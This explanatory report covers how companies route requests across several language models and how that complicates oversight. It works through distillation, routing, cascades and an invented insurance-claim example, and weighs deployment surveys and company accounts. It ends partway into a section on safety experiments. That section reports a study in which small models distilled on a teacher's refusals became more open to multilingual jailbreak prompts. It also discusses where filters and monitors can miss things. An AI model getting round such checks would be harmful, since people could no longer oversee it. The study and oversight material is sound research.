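# Overseeing AI when companies route work across several models

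## How one request comes to pass through several models

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes a reply one short piece of text (a token) at a time. Companies use them to answer customers, read documents and write software. A model's provider is the organisation that develops it and supplies it to others, while a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or product. The deployer's software usually reaches the model through an API, a connection that carries a request to the provider's computers and returns the answer.

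Models differ widely in size and price. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small model is cheaper, faster and less capable, and a company can buy it from a provider or run it on its own machines. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, counts a model as small if it fits on an ordinary consumer device and answers a single user quickly enough to be practical. In 2025 that covered most models with fewer than ten billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. By the paper's estimate, a model with seven billion parameters needs 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than one with 70 to 175 billion. That difference gives companies a good reason to keep the frontier model for work that needs it.

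Dividing the work complicates oversight, which is how people notice, stop and answer for what the models do. Providers give each model its own safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. When a piece of work passes through three models, each has had different safety training, and several organisations may each hold part of the text.

### Distillation, fine-tuning and compression

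Many small models get their abilities from larger ones through distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana. They observed that the probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers carry information. Given a picture of a BMW, an image classifier may rate a garbage truck as very unlikely but still many times more likely than a carrot, which is information that the label "BMW" alone doesn't contain.

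One form of distillation therefore has the student match the teacher's probabilities. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give the example of a cat photograph for which the teacher's probabilities are 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. Developers often soften such figures with a setting called temperature. Raising it from 1 to 2 would turn these four into about 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08, so that the less likely animals count for more in training. The student then learns by reducing a combined error:

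$$\text{error} = \text{error on the true label} + \lambda \sum_k p_T(k)\,\log\frac{p_T(k)}{p_S(k)}$$

Here $p_T(k)$ and $p_S(k)$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for answer $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on matching the teacher. The sum is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose a student also gave "cat" 0.72 but shared the rest equally among the other animals. It would do as well as the teacher on the label but still incur a penalty of about 0.10 from the sum, because its probabilities would not reflect the resemblance to a fox.

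Hinton and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they also trained the small network to match the large network's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one setting, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. A student can therefore learn behaviour that its training examples never showed directly, but finding out whether safety behaviour survives distillation would take separate experiments.

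With a language model, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token at every position in a text. Providers of closed models often withhold these probabilities, so developers usually train the student on the teacher's written answers instead. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project to build a language model for statistics, collected answers through the teacher's API and used them as training examples. According to *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), recent industrial models rely mainly on text that a teacher has written.

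The teacher and student can come from different developers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on the written reasoning of its own R1 model. The student can also be as large as its teachers. In a newer practice the article describes, the student writes its own answers and several specialised teachers, usually the same size as the student, score every token. DeepSeek and others use this method to merge the specialists into one model.

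Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional examples. If a teacher model wrote those examples, the same training run is both fine-tuning and distillation, as *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Compression means making a model smaller or cheaper to run. A developer can compress a model without a teacher, by cutting out parts of the network (pruning) or storing its parameters less precisely. These methods can also be combined. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) pairs repeated pruning with probability matching, which recovers lost accuracy. A "derivative model" is any model that a developer makes from another by distillation, fine-tuning or compression.

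### Routing, cascades and chains

A company can send all its work to one frontier model, give a narrow task such as sorting emails to a small specialised model, or use several models together. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* recommends using several models wherever a system also needs general conversation or reasoning. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey paper, goes further, making small models the default and reserving large ones for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgement. Both works argue for a design, so evidence of how common it is has to come from surveys and usage records.

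Companies combine models in several ways, and the differences matter for oversight. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) defines routing as a single decision that sends each request to one model from a pool. The software that makes this decision is called the router. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of sending common questions to the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and unusual ones to the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5.

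A router may use a simple rule or a trained model of its own. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scores each candidate model as (1 − λ) × expected quality − λ × expected cost and chooses the highest score. The company sets λ between 0 and 1, with higher values giving more weight to saving money. If a frontier model has expected quality 0.9 and cost 0.6, and a small model has 0.8 and 0.1, then at λ = 0.1 the frontier model scores 0.75 and the small model 0.71, so the router picks the frontier model. At λ = 0.5 the scores are 0.15 and 0.35, so it picks the small model. In this example, raising λ to save money also changes which model's safety training applies to the request, and the formula has no separate term for safety.

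A cascade tries the cheap model first. Software then checks the answer and passes the request to a stronger model if the answer looks poor. Routing works well when a company can predict quality in advance, and a cascade when it can judge an answer reliably afterwards, according to *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024). That paper also proposes a hybrid, which can pick any model at each step instead of following a fixed order. For oversight, the practical difference is that after an escalation two models have received the same text, and a discarded answer may sit in somebody's logs. A fallback resembles a cascade but has a different trigger: it passes a request to another model after the first one fails or a safety filter stops it. (A safety filter is a separate classifier that reads a model's input or output and can block, flag or redirect it.)

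In a chain, each model handles one step and works from the previous model's output. Anthropic gives the example of writing an outline, checking it, and then writing the document from it. One model could do all three steps, but a company can just as easily assign each to a different model. A mistake can then pass from one model to the next. Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, reviewed 2,289 studies and recorded this problem in 46% of the work on dividing tasks among agents (programs that use a model to carry out steps of a task). That figure measures how often researchers report the problem and is only weak evidence of how often it occurs in working systems.

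Mai and colleagues also distinguish the use of several models from mixture-of-experts, a design in which a component inside one model sends each token to a few of that model's internal parts. People call that routing too, but the developer trains and releases the whole network as one model, so a company using it has one model to oversee.

Routing can form a chain within a conversation, because the router can choose a different model at each turn and the next model receives the previous model's reply as part of its input. Xue and colleagues describe a user who discusses COVID symptoms and then asks "what should I eat?" If the router processes only the last message, it lacks the information that the question concerns an illness. In WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with AI, 41% have more than one turn.

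### An insurance claim, step by step

In this invented example, a home insurer has an assistant that drafts replies to customers' emails. The assistant's requests pass through a gateway, the shared service that connects the company's applications to all their models and may include a router, filters and logs. A customer writes that a pipe under her bathroom burst on Saturday night and brought down the kitchen ceiling, where there had been a damp patch since spring. The electricity is off, she says, and her father, who lives with her, depends on an electric oxygen machine.

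The assistant first sends the email to a provider's small model, with instructions to fill in a form with the date, cause, damage and cost. This model has the safety training the provider gave it, which may differ from the frontier model's. The provider's computers receive the whole email, and the contract limits what the provider may do with it. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, for example, lets the company use a business customer's text to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but not to improve its products without the customer's consent. The insurer's staff can also see the email in the application, and in the gateway's logs if the gateway keeps the text. The model returns the form with the cause given as "leak from bathroom pipe, damp since spring". The form has no field for anyone's health, so it omits the oxygen machine.

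Next, an in-house student model classifies the claim. The insurer used to pay for a frontier model to do this. It replaced that model by following much the same steps as those in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*: log the calls, remove personal details, group the requests into recurring tasks, choose a small model for each task and train it on the logged answers. The paper's rule of thumb is that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. OpenAI's agreement allows customers to train classifiers on its models' outputs, as long as they do not distribute or sell the classifiers.

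It is hard to say which safety training applies to the student. The developer of the original small model may have given it some. The insurer then trained it further on thousands of claim labels, none of which involved refusing anything, and the teacher's safety training could carry over only to the extent that those labels reflected it. The text at this step stays within the insurer, so no outside provider filters it or checks it for abuse. Given "damp since spring", the student returns the label "gradual leak". The policy covers burst pipes but excludes gradual leaks.

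Finally, a frontier model from the same provider, with its own safety training, receives the form and the label and drafts a courteous letter refusing the claim. In this request, the provider can see the form, the label and the draft, but not the original email, and the request may not show any link to the earlier extraction request. None of the three models received a harmful request, so there was nothing for safety training to refuse. The error came from the missing word "burst", and the urgency was lost when the line about the father was left out.

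The insurer could also add a router that sends letters about small claims to the cheaper model, and a cascade that repeats the extraction on the frontier model whenever a field is blank. Two similar claims could then pass through different models. To find out which models handled a claim, staff would need a trace, the linked record of every model call and tool call made for one task.

Real insurers already divide claims in this way, though not always among different models. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 for food spoilage claims under AUD 500. Seven agents plan the work, guard data security, check cover, confirm the weather, look for fraud, calculate the payment and summarise the decisions. A claims professional then decides whether to pay. The article does not name the models behind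 the agents. Allianz has since announced that it is developing agents with Anthropic for work from intake documents to claims processing.

### Where oversight could sit

The invented claim offers five places for oversight, and each leaves something out.

| Place | What it covers in the example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inside each model | That model's own reply | Everything the other two models do |
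| The provider's service | Requests to the small model and the frontier model | The in-house student, and the link between the two requests |
| The company's gateway | All three calls, if the student also runs behind it | Which calls belong to one claim, unless the application attaches a reference |
| The application | The email, form, label and letter together | Patterns across the company's other applications |
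| Named people | What the letter would mean for the customer | Anything their screen leaves out |

Anthropic's guide suggests adding checks to the application, in ordinary code, between the steps of a chain, and pauses where an agent waits for a person. It also suggests having one model screen requests while another answers them, and reports that this tends to work better than using one call for both. That report is based on practitioners' experience, and the guide gives no measurements.

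Oversight at these places involves monitoring, filtering and accountability, which people easily confuse. Monitoring means recording and examining what the models do, during the work or afterwards, to find problems. Filtering means blocking, flagging or redirecting a particular input or output. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must answer for the result and fix what goes wrong.

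Filtering, monitoring and accountability have different requirements, so they can be handled in different places. A filter has to work within the request, and it needs little context to catch plainly dangerous text. It would pass the insurer's letter, which contains nothing dangerous. Monitoring benefits from seeing many cases. Someone reviewing a month of claims could notice that refusals for gradual leaks had doubled since the insurer installed a new student model, which no single letter would show. Accountability depends on authority, and it can rest with an organisation that runs neither the filter nor the monitor. OpenAI's agreement already divides the work this way. The provider may examine text to prevent abuse, while the customer is solely responsible for how it uses the outputs and for judging whether they are accurate.

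Project Nemo makes a similar division inside one company. One agent writes up what the other agents decided, and Allianz says ultimate responsibility always rests with a claims professional. How much that person can catch depends on what they are shown. In the invented case, a handler who approved the letter after seeing only the form and the label would be responsible for a mistake she had no way to spot. If the customer's email appeared beside the draft, she could see the word "burst".

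## How companies deploy models: surveys, interviews and usage records

The insurer in the example used three models for one claim. Estimates of how common this is depend on what a survey counts. A survey may count companies that use several models across their software, such as one in a claims assistant and another in a tool for programmers. It may count single applications that use several models, as when a router sends letters about small claims to a small model and the rest to a frontier model. Or it may count single requests that pass through several models, as the burst-pipe email did.

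The oversight a company needs depends on whether it uses several models across its applications, within one application or within one request. If each application has one model, the company can test and monitor each application separately, and the main extra task is to keep a list of which model runs where. If an application uses several models, two customers who ask the same thing may get answers from models with different safety training, so staff need to test every model the router can choose. If one request passes through several models, mistakes can also pass from one model to the next, and staff need a trace to find where a mistake began. Many published figures cover the use of multiple models by company, a few cover it by application and almost none cover it by request.

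### Companies with several models

Five sources give figures for companies or for people who work in them. Two use telemetry, the usage data that software sends back automatically. Databricks, which sells a data and AI platform, published *State of AI Agents* (2026), and Datadog, which sells monitoring software, published *State of AI Engineering*. The other three are surveys. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports answers from executives at very large companies, which the venture capital firm a16z collected through an outside vendor. *State of Agent Engineering* presents a public survey by LangChain, which makes tools for building agents. The investment firm Amplify Partners (2026) worked with the software companies Notion and Vercel to survey engineers.

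| Source | Sample | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | Customers, from a base of more than 20,000 | August to October 2025 | 78% use two or more model families; 59% use three or more |
| Datadog | More than 1,000 customers | Mostly March 2026 | Over 70% use three or more models |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Published January 2026 | 81% use three or more model families in testing or production |
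| LangChain | 1,340 people, 63% of them in technology and 49% at companies with fewer than 100 staff | 18 November to 2 December 2025 | Over three-quarters use several models in production or development |
| Amplify Partners | 1,048 people, mostly founders and AI engineers | 2026 | 87% use several models together |

The percentages are close, given how much the samples differ in size and type of company. However, all five samples consist of people and companies that already build with AI, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all companies uses several models. In the Databricks data, for example, the 78% of customers with several model families and the 22% with one add up to 100%, so the percentages exclude customers that use no language model.

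The publishers also have something to gain from the results. Databricks recommends a single platform that supports every model, and Datadog advises companies with many models to collect detailed telemetry. Each sells what it recommends. Datadog also warns that its customers adopt cloud services more than companies in general do. Wang and colleagues disclose that a16z has invested in OpenAI, whose models rank first in their survey, and that the vendor did not choose the executives at random. In *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, a talk on the Amplify Partners survey, Yaron (2026) presents the results as a description of the respondents, not as estimates for the industry. The figures may still be right, and the agreement among five separate samples is some evidence for the overall pattern. But the publishers' interests and the sampling are reasons to treat the percentages as describing companies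 that are ahead of most others in using AI.

The sources also differ in what they count as a separate model. Databricks and Wang and colleagues count families, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. A company that uses a small Claude model and a large one has a single family in those figures, although the two models may have had different safety training. A count of families would also miss the insurer's arrangement, because its small model and frontier model came from the same provider. Datadog counts individual models, so its figures include companies that chose each model for a purpose, but also companies that have several models because they haven't switched off old versions. In March 2026, 22% of the organisations in its data still used GPT-4o and 19% used Claude Sonnet 4.5, although newer versions of both were available. GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests that Datadog examined.

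The executive survey combines testing with production. Wang and colleagues found that 44% of respondents had Anthropic's models in production, and over 63% had them in either testing or production. So the share of companies with three or more model families in production is probably well below 81%.

The share of companies with three or more model families appears to be rising, though its level is less clear. In the executive survey, it rose from 68% to 81% in less than a year. Among Databricks customers, it rose from 36% in May–July 2025 to 59% in August–October. Part of that very large three-month jump may come from models newly added to the platform, since customers can only use the models it offers.

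### Applications with several models

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked about individual applications. They interviewed 20 teams that had built agents, 14 with a system in full production and six with a pilot serving real users. Their online survey, run from July to October 2025, drew 306 valid responses, and they based their main results on the 86 that described a system in production or pilot use. Of these deployed agents, 41% used one model and 59% used several.

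This is the best figure available for applications, though the sample is small. Even if all 86 respondents answered the question and were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. Every question was optional, and several others drew only 53 to 69 answers. The researchers also recruited respondents through AI events, an online course and their own professional networks rather than at random, and they describe the study as documenting the leading edge of practice. Using several models was probably already common among people building agents in 2025, but the data aren't precise enough to tell whether the true share was closer to half or two-thirds.

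The interviews give a better idea of why teams combine models, as ten of the 20 teams did. One team, which helps software engineers deal with incidents, sent simple subtasks to smaller models and complex reasoning to powerful ones. Two teams that built voice agents combined a language model with a text-to-speech model. Three others paired a general reasoning model with specialised ones, such as models for chemistry.

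Another team ran several models because upgrading had proved difficult. It had fitted its instructions, tests and surrounding software to one model's behaviour, and a newer model could break them, so it kept the old model running beside the new one. Survey evidence suggests that this difficulty is widespread. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey by the news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system in the previous 12 months while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it was almost as simple as changing a setting.

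These cases raise quite different oversight questions, although they all count equally toward the 59%. A model that reads text aloud adds little to the problem of mismatched safety training, because the language model has already chosen the words. Keeping an old model alongside a new one does add to it, since some customers get the model with older safety training, but each request may still go to only one model. The team that divides incidents into subtasks comes closest to the insurer's case.

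The same interviews also show that much work still went to frontier models. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, which customers can use only through the provider's service. Ten of the teams named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which were among the best models available at the time. The teams said the cost of running a model was negligible next to the pay of the experts it assisted, such as doctors and senior engineers. Three teams used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because of high volumes or rules against sharing sensitive data.

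In LangChain's late 2025 survey, respondents named cost as a barrier less often than in earlier years. Cost seems to have become more important since then. In Amplify Partners' 2026 survey, 40% said that cost regularly shapes how ambitiously they use AI, and another 36% said it sometimes does. Respondents to that survey most often chose between models by type of task (44%), followed by running several models and comparing the outputs (26%), and then by cost (11%). Choosing by task type can also save money, so the 11% understates the role of price.

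That survey's wording leaves some doubt about what respondents were describing. Amplify Partners writes that 87% are "actively using multiple models together", while Yaron, presenting the same survey, refers to teams that use more than one model. An engineer who drafts code with Claude and asks GPT for a second opinion could fit either description without having built an application that uses both models.

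### Requests that pass through several models

Datadog has the closest data to a figure for single requests, and it suggests the opposite of the company figures. It found that 59% of requests to agents made only one service call and 18% made three or more, leaving 23% with two. Datadog concludes that most agents are still "monolithic", meaning each runs as a single unit instead of a group of cooperating services.

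Whether this result limits how many requests could have used several models depends on what counts as a service call. In its notes on method, Datadog describes the measure as the number of language model calls that an application makes to a service. On that reading, 59% of agent requests involved one model call and therefore one model, and at most 41% could have involved more. Elsewhere, Datadog discusses the result in terms of boundaries between services. On that reading, even requests in the 59% could have used several models, because a single service can call a small model and then a large one. Requests with several calls may also have used only one model, because an agent often calls the same model repeatedly. The figure is still a useful reminder that, although over 70% of organisations in the Datadog data use three or more models, most requests may not.

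The growth of multi-agent systems, in which one agent hands out work to others, is indirect evidence that more requests will pass through several models. Databricks reports that use of such systems on its platform grew by 327% in four months. The growth began from a low base, since the company's tool for building them launched in July 2025. By October the tool accounted for 37% of the use of the company's agent-building products. But the agents in a system can all run on the same model with different instructions, and Databricks does not report how often they run on different models.

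Companies can also send one request to several models by running them side by side. If the 26% in the Amplify Partners survey who compare outputs do so inside their applications, each of those requests reaches at least two models, and every provider involved receives the text. Some of these respondents may only mean that they compare outputs in their own work, outside any application.

Fallbacks also send some work to another model, usually after a call fails, so error rates give a rough idea of how often they could happen. Datadog found errors in 5% of model calls in February 2026 and in 2% in March. Rate limits, the caps that providers place on how much a customer can send in a given time, caused 60% of the errors in February and almost a third in March, when they accounted for nearly 8.4 million failed calls. Datadog does not report how many of the failed calls went on to another model.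 The software may have waited and tried the same one again. Fallbacks that follow a decision by a safety filter may not appear as errors.

A company that keeps traces could work out its own figure by counting those that contain more than one model name. Many could already do this, since 62% of organisations in LangChain's survey had tracing detailed enough to inspect individual steps. If a monitoring company published the same count across its customers, that would be better evidence than another survey of how many models each company has.

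### How much work goes to cheaper models

Usage records can also show how traffic divides between models. A small model that handles most of a company's requests deserves more testing than one that handles a few. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers and individual users access to hundreds of models. The main records cover November 2024 to November 2025. By the end of that period, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens and closed models handled the majority.

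The study is very large, but it covers only people who use OpenRouter, a service designed to offer many models. Creative roleplay makes up a large part of their use of open-weight models. The researchers had access to records such as the time, the model and the number of tokens, but not to the text of requests. Three of the five authors work for OpenRouter, and the other two work for a16z, the investment firm that also produced the executive survey. Neither organisation is a neutral observer of the market, though their interests differ somewhat, since a16z has a stake in OpenAI and OpenRouter sells access to many models.

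The data also has two limitations here. First, open-weight models are not necessarily small. DeepSeek, whose models handled the most tokens of any open-weight family in the study, makes some with hundreds of billions of parameters. Second, the user selected the model for each request, so the records show that many models were in use, but not how often one piece of work moved between them.

OpenRouter also offers an automatic router, which lets users set the balance between cost and quality on a scale from 0 to 10. The router picks Google's inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about a third of the time and OpenAI's more powerful GPT-5.5 about 10% of the time, according to 潘's *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, a Chinese-language article that relays reporting by the news site The Information. These figures cover only users who chose automatic routing, and they depend on where those users set the scale.

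Demand for large models is growing too. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2 December 2026) reports that business users' requests to its large reasoning models had tripled in seven months. OpenAI sells those models, so it has an interest in the finding. The finding is also compatible with a shift towards cheaper models. If a company's total use grows fivefold and its use of frontier models grows threefold, the frontier share falls.

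The most detailed record of routing inside one company comes from LiteLLM, which makes gateway software. Lo's *51% Cost Savings Reported From a Live Production Deployment* describes the log of an unnamed customer with more than 450 users. Between 15 April and 9 August 2026, the customer's routers handled 272,876 requests and sent 95% of them to models below the top tier. The customer paid $11,736, and Lo calculates that the same traffic would have cost $23,985 on top-tier models, which makes the saving 51%.

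The customer had three routers, for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. Users chose a family, and the router sorted each request into one of four levels of difficulty. In the Anthropic configuration, the two easiest levels went to Claude Haiku 4.5, the next to Claude Sonnet 5 and the hardest to Claude Opus 5. The log records only where requests went, and the customer's settings had already reserved the top model for one of the four levels. The log therefore can't support Lo's claim that 95% of requests "never needed the flagship tier", and nobody measured whether the other models' answers were as good as the top model's.

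The saving is also calculated rather than measured in a trial. Lo took the tokens each request used and repriced them at the top model's rate. He argues that this understates the saving, because top models usually write longer answers. It could also overstate it. Haiku costs a fifth as much per token as Opus. Suppose a user has to ask Haiku three times, at one cent each, to get a usable answer that Opus would have given the first time for five cents. The true saving is two cents out of five, or 40%. Lo's method prices all three attempts at the Opus rate, for a total of 15 cents and a saving of 80%. The log doesn't measure how often users repeated questions, so there is no way to tell which effect is larger. The log also includes traffic from development and testing, where simple requests may be more common than in live use.

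The changes in routing are the most relevant part of the log for oversight. The monthly saving rose from 43% in May to 61% in early August as the customer adjusted which requests went to which tier. Its applications did not change, because they kept calling a single name, such as "claude-auto-latest", and the router chose the model. An application that passed a safety test in May could have been getting more of its answers from a different model by August. The router attaches the real model's name to each response, but staff would know about the change only if they saved that name or checked the router's log.

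Nearly all of this evidence is about applications, not chains within a request, although some of the longer conversations may have moved between models.

### Uber, AT&T and Pinterest

News reports in 2026 often grouped these three companies as examples of firms that saved money by moving work to cheaper models. The companies' own statements describe three different arrangements and give less evidence of savings than some of the reports suggest.

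The most detailed account is *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026), which describes how Uber's engineers use AI to write and check software. Agents contribute to more than 70% of pull requests (proposed code changes). When an engineer starts a session, a main model divides the task into parts, assigns some of them to subagents and evaluates the results. The subagents run on a weaker and cheaper model by default, so one task can routinely pass through two or more models. Engineers can override this default. Medisetty writes that a growing share of sessions use subagents but does not give the figure.

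Uber also has agents that do one job each, such as uReview, which reviews every pull request. To choose a model for uReview, engineers built a test from real pull requests with known bugs and compared ten configurations. They measured how many bugs each one found, how many false alarms it raised, its cost and its speed. These measures suit a code reviewer, but they don't cover how a model responds to a harmful request or to hostile instructions hidden in the code. Switching models based on them could therefore change the agent's safety behaviour without anyone having checked it.

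The savings people quote for Uber are drops from their peaks of almost 34% in the cost of 1,000 model requests and 52% in the cost of a session. Medisetty explains that the company held one model fixed for this comparison to separate its own improvements from changes in the models, so the figures do not measure what Uber saved by switching models. Much of the post covers other methods, such as storing text that a model has already processed, limiting how much text an agent carries and showing engineers what each session costs. In August, Fortune (2026) reported a similar list from Uber's chief technology officer, with the default choice of model as one of several items.

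Other accounts give routing a larger role. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports that a router sends each task to the model with the best balance of cost and intelligence. Medisetty refers in general terms to routing work more intelligently but lists "dynamic model routing" among projects still in progress. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, judges "from the outside" that the biggest gain came from open-weight models, but Uber's own figures do not show this. Uber is a good example of one task passing through several models, but the evidence for how much money this saves is weak.

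AT&T is the clearest case of a company that can change models within a conversation. In *The Tokenomics Equation*, Markus (2026), the telecommunications company's chief data and AI officer, puts its average use at 45 billion tokens a day. AT&T's gateway weighs speed, cost and expected quality to choose a model at each turn.

In practice, the model may change less often than that suggests. Mark Austin, a vice president at AT&T, explains in Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy* that switching models loses the cache, the stored result of text that a model has already processed. Reading cached text costs about a tenth of the normal price. At the prices in LiteLLM's log, rereading a long conversation from Claude Opus 5's cache would cost $0.50 per million tokens, while having Haiku read it for the first time would cost $1. Staying with Opus would therefore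 be cheaper for that part of the bill, at least for the next turn. This gives companies a financial reason to keep a long conversation on one model, and AT&T's router takes it into account.

AT&T also uses chains. In an earlier interview with VentureBeat, Markus described large models that serve as "super agents" and direct smaller "worker" agents. He said a person oversees the process and the system logs every agent's actions. An employee's request may therefore reach a large model and several small ones. AT&T has made a tool for building such workflows available to more than 100,000 employees, but it has not published how many requests are handled this way.

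AT&T's figures for its use of cheaper models vary with the source and the unit. Austin told Fierce Network that the company expected to send 25% to 40% of its tokens through open-weight models in 2026, with a goal of 65% to 70%. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source*, which relays an interview in The Information, puts the share at 40% of employees' queries, with a goal of 60% to 70%. Shares of queries and tokens can differ because one long coding session can use as many tokens as thousands of short questions.

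The reported savings also vary. Markus reports cost cuts of "as much as 90%". The interview that PYMNTS relays mentions a cut of up to 56% for coding and some other advanced tasks, with a 2% fall in quality. Both figures are maximums, not averages, and neither account explains how the company measured quality. Gergely presents the second figure as a 56% cut in AT&T's whole AI bill, which is a much stronger claim than the interview supports.

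AT&T, which has about 150 uses of AI in production, is also moving established applications to different models. Austin reasons that open-weight models are six to ten months behind the frontier, so they should be able to take over any task the company gave to a closed model more than a year ago, perhaps with small changes to the instructions. Those tasks account for about 25% of AT&T's tokens. After each move, the application would look the same to its users, but a model from a different developer, with different safety training, would do the work. The VentureBeat survey suggests that some of these moves will take longer than changing the instructions would.

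Pinterest has built more of its models itself than the other two have. Pinterest's *Q2 2026 Transcript* (2026), a record of its call with investors, says the company uses its own compact models for particular jobs, along with open-weight models that it has trained further on its own data. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, said that open models cost less than 8% as much per transaction as comparable closed ones. In March, Fortune (2026) reported a similar figure, under 10%, particularly for tasks that involve images.

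Ready compared the cost with what Pinterest would pay for closed models, but did not say that it had previously paid that amount. Gergely, however, presents the difference as a saving from dropping frontier models. Ready also said that Pinterest's adapted models perform better than closed ones for its purposes, but he was speaking to investors and gave no test results. His statement is good evidence that Pinterest, which has 640 million monthly users, relies on models it has adapted itself. It does not show whether a single request to the Pinterest Assistant, its shopping helper, involves one model or several.

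### Models that companies distil themselves

No good figure is available, for late 2026 or earlier, for how many companies run models they distilled themselves. The surveys ask about fine-tuning, without distinguishing companies that trained a model on their own staff's writing from those that trained one on a frontier model's answers. The insurer's claim classifier would count as fine-tuned in any of these surveys, and the results wouldn't show that it was trained on another model's answers.

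The fine-tuning figures give a rough upper limit on distillation, because training a model on a teacher model's written answers counts as fine-tuning. In LangChain's survey, 57% of organisations did no fine-tuning, so at most 43% could have distilled a model in this way. Yaron reports that most respondents to the Amplify Partners survey did not have fine-tuning among their tools. In the interviews by Pan and colleagues, 14 of the 20 teams used models exactly as the provider supplied them. Five teams fine-tuned on examples, two of them consistently and three only for some clients. One team used models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good results. The true share that distilled models is probably well below these limits, but there is no basis for saying how far below.

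Teams that used models without fine-tuning them told Pan and colleagues that they did so because fine-tuning takes a lot of work and has to be repeated when the underlying model changes. Wang and colleagues found that large companies had moved away from fine-tuning towards better instructions and routing, although start-ups often fine-tune open-weight models.

More recent accounts describe some companies adapting models to their own work. The research firm Forrester lists companies that have released or announced models adapted with their own data, including Thomson Reuters for law and tax, the legal AI company Harvey, and the insurer Travelers for underwriting. Forrester expects better tools to speed this up but calls the current pace "still a relative trickle" across most large companies. AT&T has adapted Google's Gemma 4 into models for the telecommunications industry. In Koetsier's *ATT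 & SLMs*, Markus puts the average size of AT&T's small models at four to seven billion parameters. These accounts describe fine-tuning or further training, but none reports that a larger model wrote the training examples, which would be a form of distillation. Pinterest's call with investors doesn't mention distillation either.

Companies that adapt a model usually keep using others as well. Four of the five fine-tuning teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed combined their own model with unmodified models from a provider. In the Amplify Partners survey, 45% of respondents used open-weight models, and over 90% of those respondents also used closed ones. The people responsible for an adapted model will therefore often have to oversee it alongside models whose training they know much less about.

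A company can also use a distilled model that it didn't make. Providers rarely say which of their small models are distilled, or from which models, though DeepSeek did disclose that it trained Qwen and Llama models on R1's reasoning. Telemetry records a model's name but not how its developer trained it. The number of companies that depend on distilled models could be much larger than the number that fine-tune. The home insurer knows where its claim classifier came from because its own staff trained it, but it may have no way to find out whether the small model that first read the customer's email was also distilled.

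## Experiments on what distillation does to safety behaviour

Whether it matters that a small model was distilled depends on how learning from another model affects its safety behaviour. Researchers have observed students keeping their teacher's refusals, losing refusals they already had, and picking up faults that appear nowhere in their training examples. In one case, the outcome differed between students trained on the same examples.

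In most of these tests, researchers send a model a fixed set of harmful requests, and another model labels each answer safe or unsafe. The attack success rate is the percentage of requests that get an unsafe answer. Other tests give the model an ordinary task and record whether it chooses a harmful way of doing it. A student model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

### Copying a stronger model's refusals

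The most direct way to pass on safety is to train a smaller model on a safe model's refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They sent it about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three open-weight students, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, on its replies. All three could already refuse most harmful requests. The researchers tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge.

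The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts, a lower rate than any student had at the start. Even so, the students' attack success rates rose after they trained on its replies:

| Student | Before training | After training on all the teacher's replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
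| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

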